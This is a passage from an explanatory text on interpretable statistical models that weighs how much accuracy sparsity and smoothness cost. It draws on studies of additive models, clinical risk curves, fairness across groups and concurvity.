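This is no longer practical with hundreds of features, especially if there are more features than cases. If most effects are probably straight, GAMSEL or SPLAM will leave the fewest curves to inspect, and SPLAM has handled tens of thousands of features. If most effects are probably curved, the adaptive method of Meier and colleagues or the linked penalties of Haris and colleagues fit better. Directly limiting the number of features is most attractive when many features are correlated and the noise is moderate, because it keeps fewer features and doesn't shrink their effects.

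For data with real thresholds, such as tax bands or age limits, FLAM gives a short list of steps that a reader can check against the rules. An EBM needs little tuning and also finds thresholds, but its many small steps make a real threshold harder to tell from noise. GAMI-Net is worth the extra work mainly when there is plenty of data and a few interactions matter.

None of these penalties counts turning points, but a modeller can still fit the model with several values of λ, count the turning points in each version, and choose the simplest one that predicts well enough.

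## How much accuracy do sparsity and smoothness cost?

A simplified model can predict better than a detailed one, equally well, or worse. It depends on whether the missing detail was real and whether the data were good enough to measure it. Statisticians split a model's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is variation that no model with these features could predict, such as the effect of a seller's impatience. The other two parts, bias and variance, describe what would happen if the same kind of model were fitted to many different samples of flats. Bias is the difference between the average fit and the truth, and variance is how much the individual fits scatter around their average. Dropping a feature or smoothing a curve usually raises bias and lowers variance. Accuracy improves if the variance falls by more than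 the squared bias rises.

### What decides the cost

Suppose flat prices scatter around the best possible prediction with a standard deviation of 20, in thousands, so the noise variance is 20² = 400. Suppose also that the ten weak features in the larger flat model are unrelated to each other and each has a straight-line effect of size 1. Leaving one out adds 1 to the expected squared error. Keeping it adds about 400/n with n flats, because its weight has to be estimated from the data. The two increases are equal at 400 flats.

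| Flats in the data | Typical error with the ten weak features | Typical error without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.0 | 20.2 |
| 400 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 4,000 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

Typical error here is the square root of the expected squared error, ignoring any error in the effects of area and age. Even with unlimited data, the ten features would reduce the typical error by only about 250 per flat. If each weak feature had a curve with five numbers to estimate, instead of a line with one, the break-even point would rise to roughly 2,000 flats.

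Dropping a redundant feature doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other features contain the same information. But a feature can be highly correlated with another without being redundant. The formula for a child's age, for example, used height and weight, which were closely correlated, but its predictions were clearly worse without weight.

Smoothing over a real jump often adds little error on average. Suppose prices drop by 15 when a building's ten-year guarantee ends, and a smooth curve spreads the drop over four years. The curve misprices flats right next to the ten-year mark by up to 7.5, but if building ages are evenly spread over 40 years, the typical error rises only from 20 to 20.05. That increase would barely show in a benchmark, although the mispricing matters to the few people selling those flats.

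Ignoring a strong interaction can reduce accuracy far more. Suppose an extra square metre adds 5 in new buildings and 3 in old ones, with half of the flats in each, and floor areas have a standard deviation of 20 m². The best additive model uses 4 for every flat, so it is off by 20 for any flat that is 20 m² larger or smaller than average. This adds 400 to the expected squared error, as much as the noise does, and the typical error rises from 20 to 28. More data would not reduce the added error, because it is all bias.

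Results on real data fit this account. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. On the numerical outcomes, the lasso was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression, despite its sparsity. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did exceptionally well on small datasets, but its accuracy declined relative to other methods as the number of cases grew. More training time did not fix this, and the formulas stayed very short even on large datasets. The researchers therefore suspect that their selection rule penalised length too heavily.

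They could also use properties of the dataset, such as how far the data departed from a linear relationship, to predict fairly well which method would do better on a numerical outcome. They could not do this for yes-or-no outcomes, where EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple method, did badly, but the ranking of the other methods changed from dataset to dataset. A modeller with a yes-or-no outcome therefore has little choice but to fit several models and compare them.

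### Is a trade-off normal?

Many researchers expect more interpretable models to be less accurate. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) says that losing interpretability had so far seemed unavoidable wherever better performance required more complexity, but it denies that complex models are always more accurate. Another survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), says they can be more accurate when the relationship being modeled is complex, the data cover a wide range of values for each feature, and there are enough cases to fit a complex model.

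There is a mathematical reason to expect some loss of accuracy. Every additive model also belongs to the larger class of models that allow interactions, so the best model in that class is at least as accurate as the best additive one. With unlimited data and a perfect search, a restriction can never improve accuracy. This argument doesn't establish how large the loss is, or whether it outweighs the extra variance of a flexible model fitted to limited data.

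Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, argue that interpretable models generally do not lose accuracy. On tabular data, they say, most machine learning methods predict about equally well. They consider the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model a false one. (A black box is a model too complicated for people to follow.)

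Their argument relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a given class that have an error within a chosen margin of the lowest. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it is likely to contain at least one simple model.

The flat example shows how such a set can become large. With unlimited data, leaving out k of the ten weak features raises the squared error from 400 to 400 + k. There are 1,024 ways to keep or drop the ten features. If the modeller accepts any model within 1% of the lowest squared error, they can drop up to four features, and 386 of the combinations qualify. Within 2.5%, all 1,024 qualify, including the plain model with only area and age. But if the noise were 40 instead of 400, the modeller could drop at most one feature within the 2.5% margin,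 and 11 combinations would qualify.

The argument is therefore strongest for noisy outcomes, such as whether someone will repay a loan, and for data with many overlapping features. It fails when every accurate model has to include the same complicated component. In the example with new and old buildings, all the models close to the lowest error include the interaction, so none of them is additive. Even when a simple, accurate model exists, a modeller may not find it. Simple models also don't have to be additive. A short decision tree can contain interactions, so it may be accurate on data where every additive model does badly.

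### Additive models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for additive models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, they compared seven types of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets, tuning the methods extensively over 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. Choosing an interpretable model therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it can still reduce it a lot on a particular dataset.

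Such costs are common in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026). The paper compares several models on 24 datasets, including an EBM without interactions and XGBoost, a widely used black box that adds up many decision trees. The researchers count a difference as a win only if it exceeds the larger of the two models' standard deviations over five rounds of cross-validation. By that rule, XGBoost beat this EBM on 16 datasets, lost on two and drew on six. It won on 11 of the 14 datasets with numerical outcomes but only five of the ten with yes-or-no outcomes.

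The paper also introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs), a compromise between the two. A CALM can have several effect curves for one feature, each for a different group of cases. In the paper's model of hourly bike rentals, for instance, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 to predicted rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

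To build a CALM, the researchers first train XGBoost. For each feature whose effect varies a lot in that model, they grow a small decision tree that splits the cases into groups in which the effect varies less. They keep only the trees that bring the simpler model noticeably closer to XGBoost, then fit one curve per group to the original data.

| Dataset and measure | Additive EBM | CALM | EBM with pairwise interactions | XGBoost |
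|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending (accuracy) | 68.3% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| Adult, income (accuracy) | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Churn, lost customers (accuracy) | 88.7% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Bike Sharing, hourly rentals (error) | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Airfoil, noise level (error) | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 |

The additive model was more accurate than the black box on COMPAS and equally accurate on Adult. On the other three datasets it was less accurate, mostly because it left out interactions between features. Allowing pairs of features to interact eliminated the gap to XGBoost on Churn and removed about 83% of it on Airfoil and 75% on Bike Sharing.

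The researchers used fixed settings, so some of these gaps might change with tuning. For example, XGBoost's poor result on COMPAS may be partly due to overfitting. Differences in tuning could also explain why Kruschel and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about additive models.

By the same rule, CALMs never did worse than the additive EBM. Where XGBoost had an advantage, they closed a median of 37% of the gap for numerical outcomes and 31% for yes-or-no outcomes, with about eight extra curves per model. But on data from a power plant, the procedure found no interaction worth including, so the CALM was an additive model, and XGBoost's error was 15% lower than the CALM's.

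These comparisons mostly measure how much accuracy a model loses by being additive. An EBM is neither smooth nor sparse, so its results don't show how much accuracy would be lost by simplifying it further.

### Can people read the compromise?

A CALM is a useful compromise only if people can read it. In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects bike rentals, using either a CALM's curves or the main curve and heat maps of a model with pairwise interactions. They were right 54% of the time with the CALM and 34% with the other model (p < 0.05). Among the 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65.4% and 30.8%.

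The averages combine only two questions for each format. One asked how much time has to pass before the effect of the hour cuts predicted rentals by 50, and the CALM led on it by 40% to 12%. On the other, it led by 68% to 56%. Everyone also used the CALM before the heat maps, after five warm-up questions about such curves. The researchers advise caution because they did not vary the order.

Nobody in the study used an ordinary additive model, so it is unclear how much less readable a CALM is. Its curves have one complication that ordinary effect curves lack. In the bike model, the effect of temperature switches to a different curve between 6 and 7 am, so the hour's curve alone doesn't show how the prediction changes between those hours. The switch adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other features. The plot marks such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction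 of the extra change.

### Models with every pair of features

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, go further and include a joint effect for every pair of features. Their model, CoGA²M, builds its curves and surfaces from splines at three levels of detail. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods for numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 for both yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with more than two categories. The paper describes these results as in the top third, though 11th of 29 is just outside it.

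A second test gives a reason to accept a restriction even when it somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. The researchers cut a connected region out of each dataset, trained models on the rest, and tested them inside the region. CoGA²M lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a black box similar to XGBoost, on 18 of 22 datasets. Its R² fell by 0.25 less on average, but two datasets with very large differences raise that average, and the median difference was about 0.12.

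The researchers credit the smooth structure of splines, but the test doesn't isolate smoothness, because they set the weight of their smoothness penalty to zero and the two methods differ in many other ways. CoGA²M is also not sparse, since it has 190 pairs of features for a dataset with 20 features.

Earlier comparisons were smaller or less direct. In *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (2022), Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues tested five models with additive constraints against six standard methods on 12 datasets, mostly with default settings. They note that splines are often too smooth for real data, which is why later additive models use trees or neural networks. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex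 ones.

### Reading a trade-off curve

A modeller who has fitted many versions of a model can plot each version's error against its complexity. Some versions are poor choices because another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The rest form the Pareto front, where switching to a version that is better on one measure always means accepting a worse result on the other.

Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, used a genetic algorithm to find such a front for models that predict California house values from eight features. The algorithm starts with 80 random additive models. For each feature, a model either leaves it out, fits a straight line or fits a spline with its own smoothing strength. The algorithm then combines and alters the better models for 50 generations. They ran the search with five random seeds and picked three models from each front.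 Their baseline was an additive model with a spline for every feature. The table shows averages over the five seeds, with errors in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

| Model | Test error | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.673 | 0.440 |
| Lowest error | 0.652 | 0.280 |
| Compromise | 0.683 | 0.114 |
| Lowest complexity | 0.734 | 0.051 |

For every seed, the lowest-error model was both simpler and more accurate than the baseline, so the baseline is not on the front. Simplifying the baseline therefore did not reduce accuracy at first, but the comparison favours the genetic models because the paper describes no similar search for the baseline's settings.

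Further along the front, simpler models have higher error. Going from the lowest-error model to the compromise cuts the complexity score by 0.167 and raises the error by 0.030. Going from the compromise to the simplest model cuts the score by only 0.063 and raises the error by 0.052. For each unit of complexity removed, the error rises more than four times as much in the second step as in the first. The compromise is at the bend in the curve, which researchers call the knee.

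Shankar and Cohen describe the compromise as typically comparable to the baseline or better. Its mean error was slightly higher, and it beat the baseline for two of the five seeds. With so few runs, this difference could easily be chance. The much lower complexity score is consistent across seeds, but its meaning depends on the formula:

complexity = 0.70 × average interval width + 0.30 × share of features in use

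Interval width is the width of the 95% confidence interval around an effect, as a fraction of the range of house values. No part of the formula measures bends or turning points, although according to the abstract the score also captures smoothness. Heavier smoothing tends to narrow the intervals, but so does more data, and a very wiggly curve can have narrow intervals if there are enough cases.

Under these weights, an extra feature adds 0.30/8 = 0.0375 to the score, the same as widening the average interval by about 5% of the range of house values. The paper gives no reason to think that readers would find these two changes equally troublesome. The formula also implies that the simplest models use only one feature, because two would already give a score of 0.075. An error only 9% above the baseline's would be surprisingly good for a single feature, so the software may have calculated the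 score in some other way.

The CALM results include an additive EBM for the same California data, with an error of 0.55, well below the 0.652 of the best spline models, which are also additive. The studies used different test data and settings, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that requiring smooth curves can reduce accuracy more than dropping a few features does when effects change abruptly, as those of latitude and longitude probably do near expensive cities.

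The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in CALMs varies with the data. Each extra level in a feature's decision tree can double the number of curves for that feature. On the bike data, the error falls from 100.2 with no splits to 73.7 with one level, 62.4 with two and 56.7 with three, and then more slowly to 48.7 with six. On the Adult data, a model with six levels is no more accurate than one with none, so the plain additive model is the obvious choice.

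### Choosing a point on the curve

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity gradually. The modeller can then see how much accuracy each step gains, but still has to decide when to stop.

The one-standard-error rule answers this with the uncertainty in the error estimates. Suppose ten-fold cross-validation gives these results for models of flat prices:

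| Features | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 20.3 |
| 8 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 20.1 |

The model with eight features has the lowest error. If its errors in the ten folds have a standard deviation of 1.9, the standard error is 1.9/√10 = 0.6. The rule allows any model with an error up to 20.6 and picks the simplest, which has two features.

This assumes that a difference smaller than one standard error is not worth any extra complexity. But the standard error depends on the data. With far more flats, it might be 0.06, and we would then choose the model with eight features from the same table, even though the model with two features would be just as easy to read as it is now. The standard error is also only approximate, because the folds share most of their training data.

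A fixed allowance, such as Hastie and Tibshirani's 1% margin for choosing smoother curves, does not depend on sample size. Using it assumes that 1% matters equally everywhere, but when the outcome is very noisy, 1% of the total error may be most of what a model could remove.

Choosing the knee assumes that the two axes have sensible scales. If Shankar and Cohen had given more weight to the number of features, the knee could have appeared at a different model. The rules can also select different models. Their lowest-error model has a standard error of about 0.009 over the five seeds, so a one-standard-error rule would allow errors up to about 0.662 and exclude the compromise at 0.683.

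Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, let the modeller set the price of complexity directly. For yes-or-no outcomes, their method can minimise

share of training cases misclassified + C × number of terms

Here C is the most training accuracy the modeller would give up to remove one term. With 1,000 training cases and C = 0.005, a term stays only if it corrects more than five cases. A doctor or a loan officer can discuss C more easily than an abstract λ. Using C assumes that every term is equally hard to read, that all mistakes are equally serious, and that training accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on new cases. The last assumption is safer for small models than for large ones.

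The framework also allows hard limits, such as no more than five terms. A limit makes sense when the format requires one, for instance if nurses have to add up a score by hand. In other cases, choosing a limit requires knowing how much readers can handle, and the experiments with people don't support any particular number.

A modeller who knows how errors affect a decision can set an acceptable error and choose the simplest model that meets it. If an estate agent's quotes only need to be within 25,000 of the sale price for most flats, the agency can use the simplest model that achieves this. It should then test that model on flats not used to choose it, because when many models are compared, the low error of the best one is usually partly due to luck.

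## What can a sparse or smooth model hide?

An agency that picks the simplest model within its error limit knows how far off its quotes are for most flats. But it can't tell from that figure which effects the model leaves out, or whether the model always misprices the same kinds of flat.

### Where a dropped effect goes

Suppose that each year of age really lowers the price of a flat by 2, and each step down in energy class lowers it by 10. Older flats tend to have worse ratings, by one class for every ten years on average. If a modeller leaves out the energy class, age takes over part of its effect:

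−2 + (−10 × 0.1) = −3 a year

This is the slope of the age effect in the plain flat model. That model has no separate effect for energy class, but its age curve would include an energy class effect.

| Ten-year-old flat | True effect of age and energy class | Effect in the model without energy class |
|---|---|---|
| Best energy class | −20 | −30 |
| One class lower, typical for its age | −30 | −30 |
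| Two classes lower | −40 | −30 |

An owner who took the model as a description of the market would conclude that insulation adds nothing to the price, when each class gained actually adds 10. If a subsidy led many owners of old flats to insulate them, the model would underprice all of those flats.

This problem barely affects the model's accuracy. If ratings among flats of the same age have a standard deviation of half a class, leaving ratings out raises the typical error only from 20 to 20.6. If age determined the rating exactly, the error would not rise at all. So when a sparse model leaves out a variable, that is no evidence that the variable has no effect.

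The same calculation gives the height coefficient in the formula for a child's age when weight is left out. It is 2.12 − 0.94 × 0.9 = 1.27, where 0.9 is the correlation between height and weight. When effects are curves, leaving out a feature can also change the shape of the remaining curves, as happened when leaving out the metro station put a bump in the age curve.

### Losses in small groups

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues looked for this problem in real data. They trained additive models on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, using EBMs, XGBoost limited to one-feature trees, splines, FLAM and some simpler methods. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. The four main methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, but their effect curves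 often disagreed. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by defendants in Broward County, Florida, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a sparse version of an EBM showed almost none.

An ordinary EBM trains trees on each feature in turn. In the sparse version, each new tree uses whichever feature reduces the error most, so a strong feature can absorb the effects of weaker ones correlated with it. To check that this version was sparser, the researchers started with each trained model's constant and added the effects back one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the error most. They scaled the error so that it was 100 for the constant alone and 0 for the full model. Feature density is the average height of the line between those two points. It is near 0 if one feature accounts for almost all of the reduction in error and about 50 if all the features contribute equally.

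By this measure, EBMs averaged 20.4 over the ten datasets and the sparse version averaged 16.2. On COMPAS, which has only six features, the scores were much closer (18.3 and 17.0).

Chang and colleagues then compared the two versions group by group on COMPAS and Adult, an income dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. The loss in the table is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

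| Group | People | Loss, ordinary EBM | Loss, sparse EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, all** | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |
| **Adult, all** | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% |
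| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.17% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | +5.37% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% |
| Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | 0.163 | +7.39% |
| Men | 21,790 | 0.321 | 0.336 | +4.78% |

The COMPAS figures are weak support for Chang and colleagues' conclusion that sparse models can be unfair to small groups. A rise of 0.030 in the average loss of 31 people is a total of 0.93. A single defendant could cause nearly all of that if the model's probability for what that person actually did fell from 50% to 20%. The sparse model did better for the 11 Native Americans. The paper gives no margins of error for any group.

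The result for "Other" in the Adult data is more reliable, since it would take about eight such people out of 271. But part of the 19.05% comes from dividing by a small initial loss. In absolute terms, this group's loss rose by 0.027, about twice the overall rise. The loss of Black people rose by a larger percentage than that of white people but by a smaller amount (0.008 against 0.014). Race also explains little of the rise for "Other", since removing it from the ordinary EBM raised this group's loss by only 1.04%. The sparse version fits the Adult data worse in general, and the way it grows trees may contribute as much to this as its sparsity.

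Removing sex as a feature from the same model gave the clearest result, because the groups were large and only one feature changed. The loss rose by 5.78% for the 10,771 women and by 1.54% for the men, and the rise for women was also larger in absolute terms.

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect such harm. It considers a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose the college has applicants with identical grades from two groups of equal size. Those with strong essays would perform at a level of 10 and the rest at 6, whichever group they come from. Strong essays are written by 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, whose schools have less money.

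Without the essays, the college has to rate all these applicants at the average, 7.8. A disadvantaged applicant with a strong essay can no longer stand out. The college also gains a reason to use group membership, which added no information when it had the essays. The advantaged group averages 8.4 and the disadvantaged group 7.2, so a college that wants accurate predictions would rate disadvantaged applicants lower.

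Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that both problems are general. They define a simple rule as one that sorts applicants into cells by some of their features and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average. If a cell mixes people of different ability, some more complicated rule matches or beats the simple one at every admission rate on both the quality of those admitted and the share from the disadvantaged group, and at some rate it does better on both. They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records, perhaps because employers began to use race as a substitute for the missing answer.

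The proof assumes that the full rule is known exactly and that this rule treats both groups alike. A real college would have to estimate the rule, and with little data the estimate could be worse than the simple rule. The proof also doesn't show how large the harm is. But it does give a reason not to assume that a model is fair because it is short enough to inspect.

### Jumps that splines smooth away

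A smooth model can keep a feature and still hide part of its effect. Chang and colleagues found two examples in models that predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive care patients. One involved the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM and FLAM curves both showed a sharp drop in risk at a ratio of 332, a value with no medical meaning. Doctors often don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332.

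The spline could not follow such a narrow drop, so its curve bent downwards over the whole range from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients whose ratio really was in that range. A reader of the spline would see a gentle dip and have no reason to suspect the data.

The other feature was systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. In the tree-based models, risk dipped near 175, 200 and 225. The researchers think doctors treat patients more aggressively once their pressure reaches these values, so that a patient just above one of them is safer than a patient just below. The spline and FLAM curves showed none of these dips.

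*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes an EBM, trained on pneumonia data, that assigned a raised risk of dying to patients with a heart rate between 38 and 125, which includes the normal range. The curve added 0.22 to their log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.25. But the data contained no patients in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91% of cases, mostly because it had been normal, and the dataset recorded missing values as zero. The model had learned the low risk of these patients at zero and gave the empty range the risk of patients whose hearts beat far too slowly or too fast.

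Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the mistake. It was visible in the EBM's curve, which was low at a heart rate of zero and then high and flat across the normal range. A heavily smoothed curve would probably have joined the two levels with a slope, which would have looked less odd. Chen and colleagues corrected the model by hand, lowering the curve between heart rates of 38 and 125 to its level at zero.

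Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues study treatment thresholds in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), first released as a preprint titled *Death by Round Numbers* (2022). A simple example shows how a threshold shows up in a risk curve. Suppose the risk of death rises by 2 percentage points for each unit of some substance in the blood, a treatment halves the risk, and doctors start the treatment at 5 units.

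| Blood level | Treated? | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 8% |
| 4.9 | no | 9.8% |
| 5 | yes | 5% |
| 7 | yes | 7% |

The drop in risk at level 5 shows that the treatment works and that it may start too late. Treating patients at level 4 would cut their risk from 8% to 4% if it helps them as much as it helps those at level 5. A smooth curve fitted to the same data would turn the drop into a low hump and give doctors less reason to ask what happens at level 5.

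Lengerich and colleagues looked for such marks in the pneumonia data, from 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, and in three versions of MIMIC that span about three decades of intensive care at one hospital. For each step in an EBM's curve, they tested whether the step fitted the outcomes better than a straight ramp would. They also searched for places where risk rises and then falls.

In the pneumonia data, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. In the oldest MIMIC data, it rose abruptly at ages 50, 55 and 60. Those steps became smoother in later versions, but a step at age 80 remained in all three versions. In the newest data, the risk linked to creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, was highest at moderately raised levels (3 to 5 mg/dL) and fell at severe ones. Hospital records showed that doctors' use of continuous kidney replacement therapy rose sharply at 3 mg/dL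 and again at 6 mg/dL.

These records make the explanation plausible but don't prove it, since patients on either side of a threshold may differ in other ways. The researchers call for prospective studies. Much of their evidence also concerns reversals rather than jumps. A spline can fit a broad hump like the one for creatinine, but the hump would disappear if the modeller forced risk to rise with creatinine, a constraint many doctors would think sensible.

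### Which jumps are real?

A stepped curve can show false jumps as well as real ones. Chang and colleagues showed this with the same blood pressure feature. They kept the real patients and their features but generated new outcomes from a spline model, so that the true curve was smooth. The tree-based models still learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Two of the three apparent treatment thresholds in the real data are at these values. The dips there may be real, but the tree-based models would have learned an abrupt change at those values even if the true curve were smooth.

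The researchers used such artificial outcomes to measure data fidelity, their term for how well a method recovers the true effect curves. For each of six datasets, they generated outcomes from five kinds of model: an EBM, XGBoost, FLAM, a spline model and a logistic regression. Every method did best on outcomes from its own kind of model, so they scored each method by its worst result over the five, on a scale where 100 is the best method and 0 the worst.

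| Method | Average worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|
| FLAM | 53.8 |
| XGBoost with one-feature trees | 52.2 |
| EBM | 38.1 |
| Splines | 35.1 |
| Sparse EBM | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.3 |

EBMs and splines scored about the same, though splines did better on four of the six datasets, including both versions of MIMIC. The researchers also measured fidelity using real outcomes. They trained each method on several random halves of the training data and averaged the models' predictions. Averaging removes most of the variance, so the remaining error is mostly noise and bias. XGBoost had the least bias, followed by FLAM, then splines and EBMs, which were close to each other.

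For splines, accuracy was a poorer guide to fidelity than for any other method, particularly when the true curves had jumps. A modeller who selects by accuracy alone can therefore end up with a spline that predicts well but misrepresents the data.

Chang and colleagues add up each method's ranks on six properties and recommend tree-based models overall. One property is feature density, and they count a high density as good. Without that property, XGBoost would come first instead of EBMs, and splines would still be well behind. Their datasets were fairly large, and they point out that assuming smoothness may help more when data are scarce.

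Error bands may help separate real jumps from noise. EBM software produces them by the bootstrap, which means refitting the model to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much each curve moves. Lengerich and colleagues used bands from 100 resamples to flag jumps that might come from sparse data.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, tested whether intervals of this kind contain the true value as often as they should. They simulated 1,000 cases from known additive models and compared 95% bootstrap intervals for an EBM's predictions with 95% intervals from a new method.

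| Features | Bootstrap: contained the truth | Bootstrap: average width | New method: contained the truth | New method: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.0% | 0.39 | 95.1% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 37.3% | 0.55 | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| 15 | 45.3% | 0.68 | 94.5% | 3.52 |
| 20 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 94.8% | 3.90 |

The bootstrap measures how much the fit varies between samples. It misses bias, such as a tendency to flatten peaks, because every refitted model shares it. The new method averages the trees instead of adding them up as an EBM does, so the fitted curves behave like a statistical estimator whose errors follow a known distribution.

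The valid intervals were five to seven times as wide, partly because the new method's predictions were less accurate in these simulations. Many small steps in a published EBM curve would probably disappear inside bands of that width.

The theory also assumes that the true curves have no jumps, although one of the simulated curves had one. It covers only numerical outcomes with constant noise, so it doesn't yet apply to deaths in hospital. The bootstrap bands therefore remain the usual tool for the MIMIC curves, and a jump that falls just outside them is weak evidence. The MIMIC samples are much larger than 1,000, which should reduce the noise but not necessarily the bias.

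A modeller who knows where a threshold is can add a step there and keep the rest of the curve smooth. For example, a model can combine a smooth age curve with a separate term that subtracts 15 once a building's ten-year guarantee has ended. The reader gets a simple curve and one sentence about the guarantee. Similarly, a yes-or-no feature for "not measured" can handle missing values separately, so that they don't distort the curve for everyone else. These methods only work for thresholds and gaps that somebody has noticed, and nobody had noticed them in the pneumonia data.

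### When the curves can trade places

Two effects can also be impossible to tell apart even when both are in the model. This happens when curves of the other features add up, exactly or nearly, to one feature's effect curve. Statisticians call this concurvity.

Suppose a model that predicts the prices of flats sold in a single year uses both the building's age and its year of construction. Each can be calculated from the other, so a modeller could add the five-year ripple to the age curve and subtract the matching ripple from the construction-year curve without changing any predicted price. The two graphs would then show large effects that cancel out for every flat.

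A curvature penalty would remove the ripples, but it doesn't determine how to divide the fall of 3 a year between the two features. A penalty on squared size assigns half to each. A fixed penalty for each feature keeps one and drops the other, though the data favour neither. Sparsity and smoothness therefore make the division look definite even though only the penalty determined it.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, studied concurvity in additive models built from neural networks and added a penalty on the average correlation between pairs of effects. In one test, the outcome equaled the first of two features. When the second was an exact copy, models without the penalty used both features, while models with it used one or the other, depending on the random starting point of training. When the correlation between the features was 0.9, the models with the penalty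 picked the right feature more often, but not always.

Checking the correlation between the features isn't enough. In another test, one feature was a random number, positive or negative, and the other was its absolute value. The ordinary correlation between the two is zero, but a V-shaped curve of the first reproduces the second exactly. The outcome was equal to the second feature, yet the network learned an effect for each feature, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.92.

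Siems and colleagues trained 120 networks on California house values, 60 with the penalty and 60 without it. In the networks without it, the effects of the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other, and the importance of correlated features varied a lot between runs. Both effects were small in the networks trained with the penalty, and the test error was about 10% higher.

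The researchers describe the penalised models as more consistent. But for some pairs of features, such as latitude and longitude, the importance of each feature clustered around two values across runs, as you would expect if each run favoured one feature of the pair. A reader could get a clear picture of what matters from a single run, then a different one from the next.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, see this as a reason to be cautious about calling such models interpretable or fit for safety-critical use. They use a simulated dataset from Kovács in which the outcome depends directly on three of seven features (1, 5 and 6). Feature 5 is roughly the square of feature 3, so a model can use a curve of feature 3 in its place.

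| Features in the model | Test error |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| 1, 5 and 6 (the true ones) | 0.528 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 |

The two small models' errors differ by 0.011, about as much as one model's error varied between runs. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.5 because of the noise. A sparse method could easily return the model with feature 3, and its reader would conclude that feature 5 has no effect.

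Zhang and colleagues also argue that removing the correlation between effects doesn't make them understandable. Their example is the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

with two features that have a correlation of 0.9. The separate terms slope down, and the joint term rises. When they fitted networks with the penalty of Siems and colleagues, the two curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a non-linear way.

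The example is weaker evidence against plain additive models than it seems. A small increase in x₁ adds 0.9 if x₁ is the smaller of the two and subtracts 0.1 if it is the larger. Each happens half the time, so an average slope of +0.4 is a fair summary, even though the formula contains the term −0.1x₁. But no case has an effect of 0.4, and the curve doesn't show this. The problem is that the model leaves out the interaction, and no penalty on the separate curves can fix that.

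### Looking at many good models

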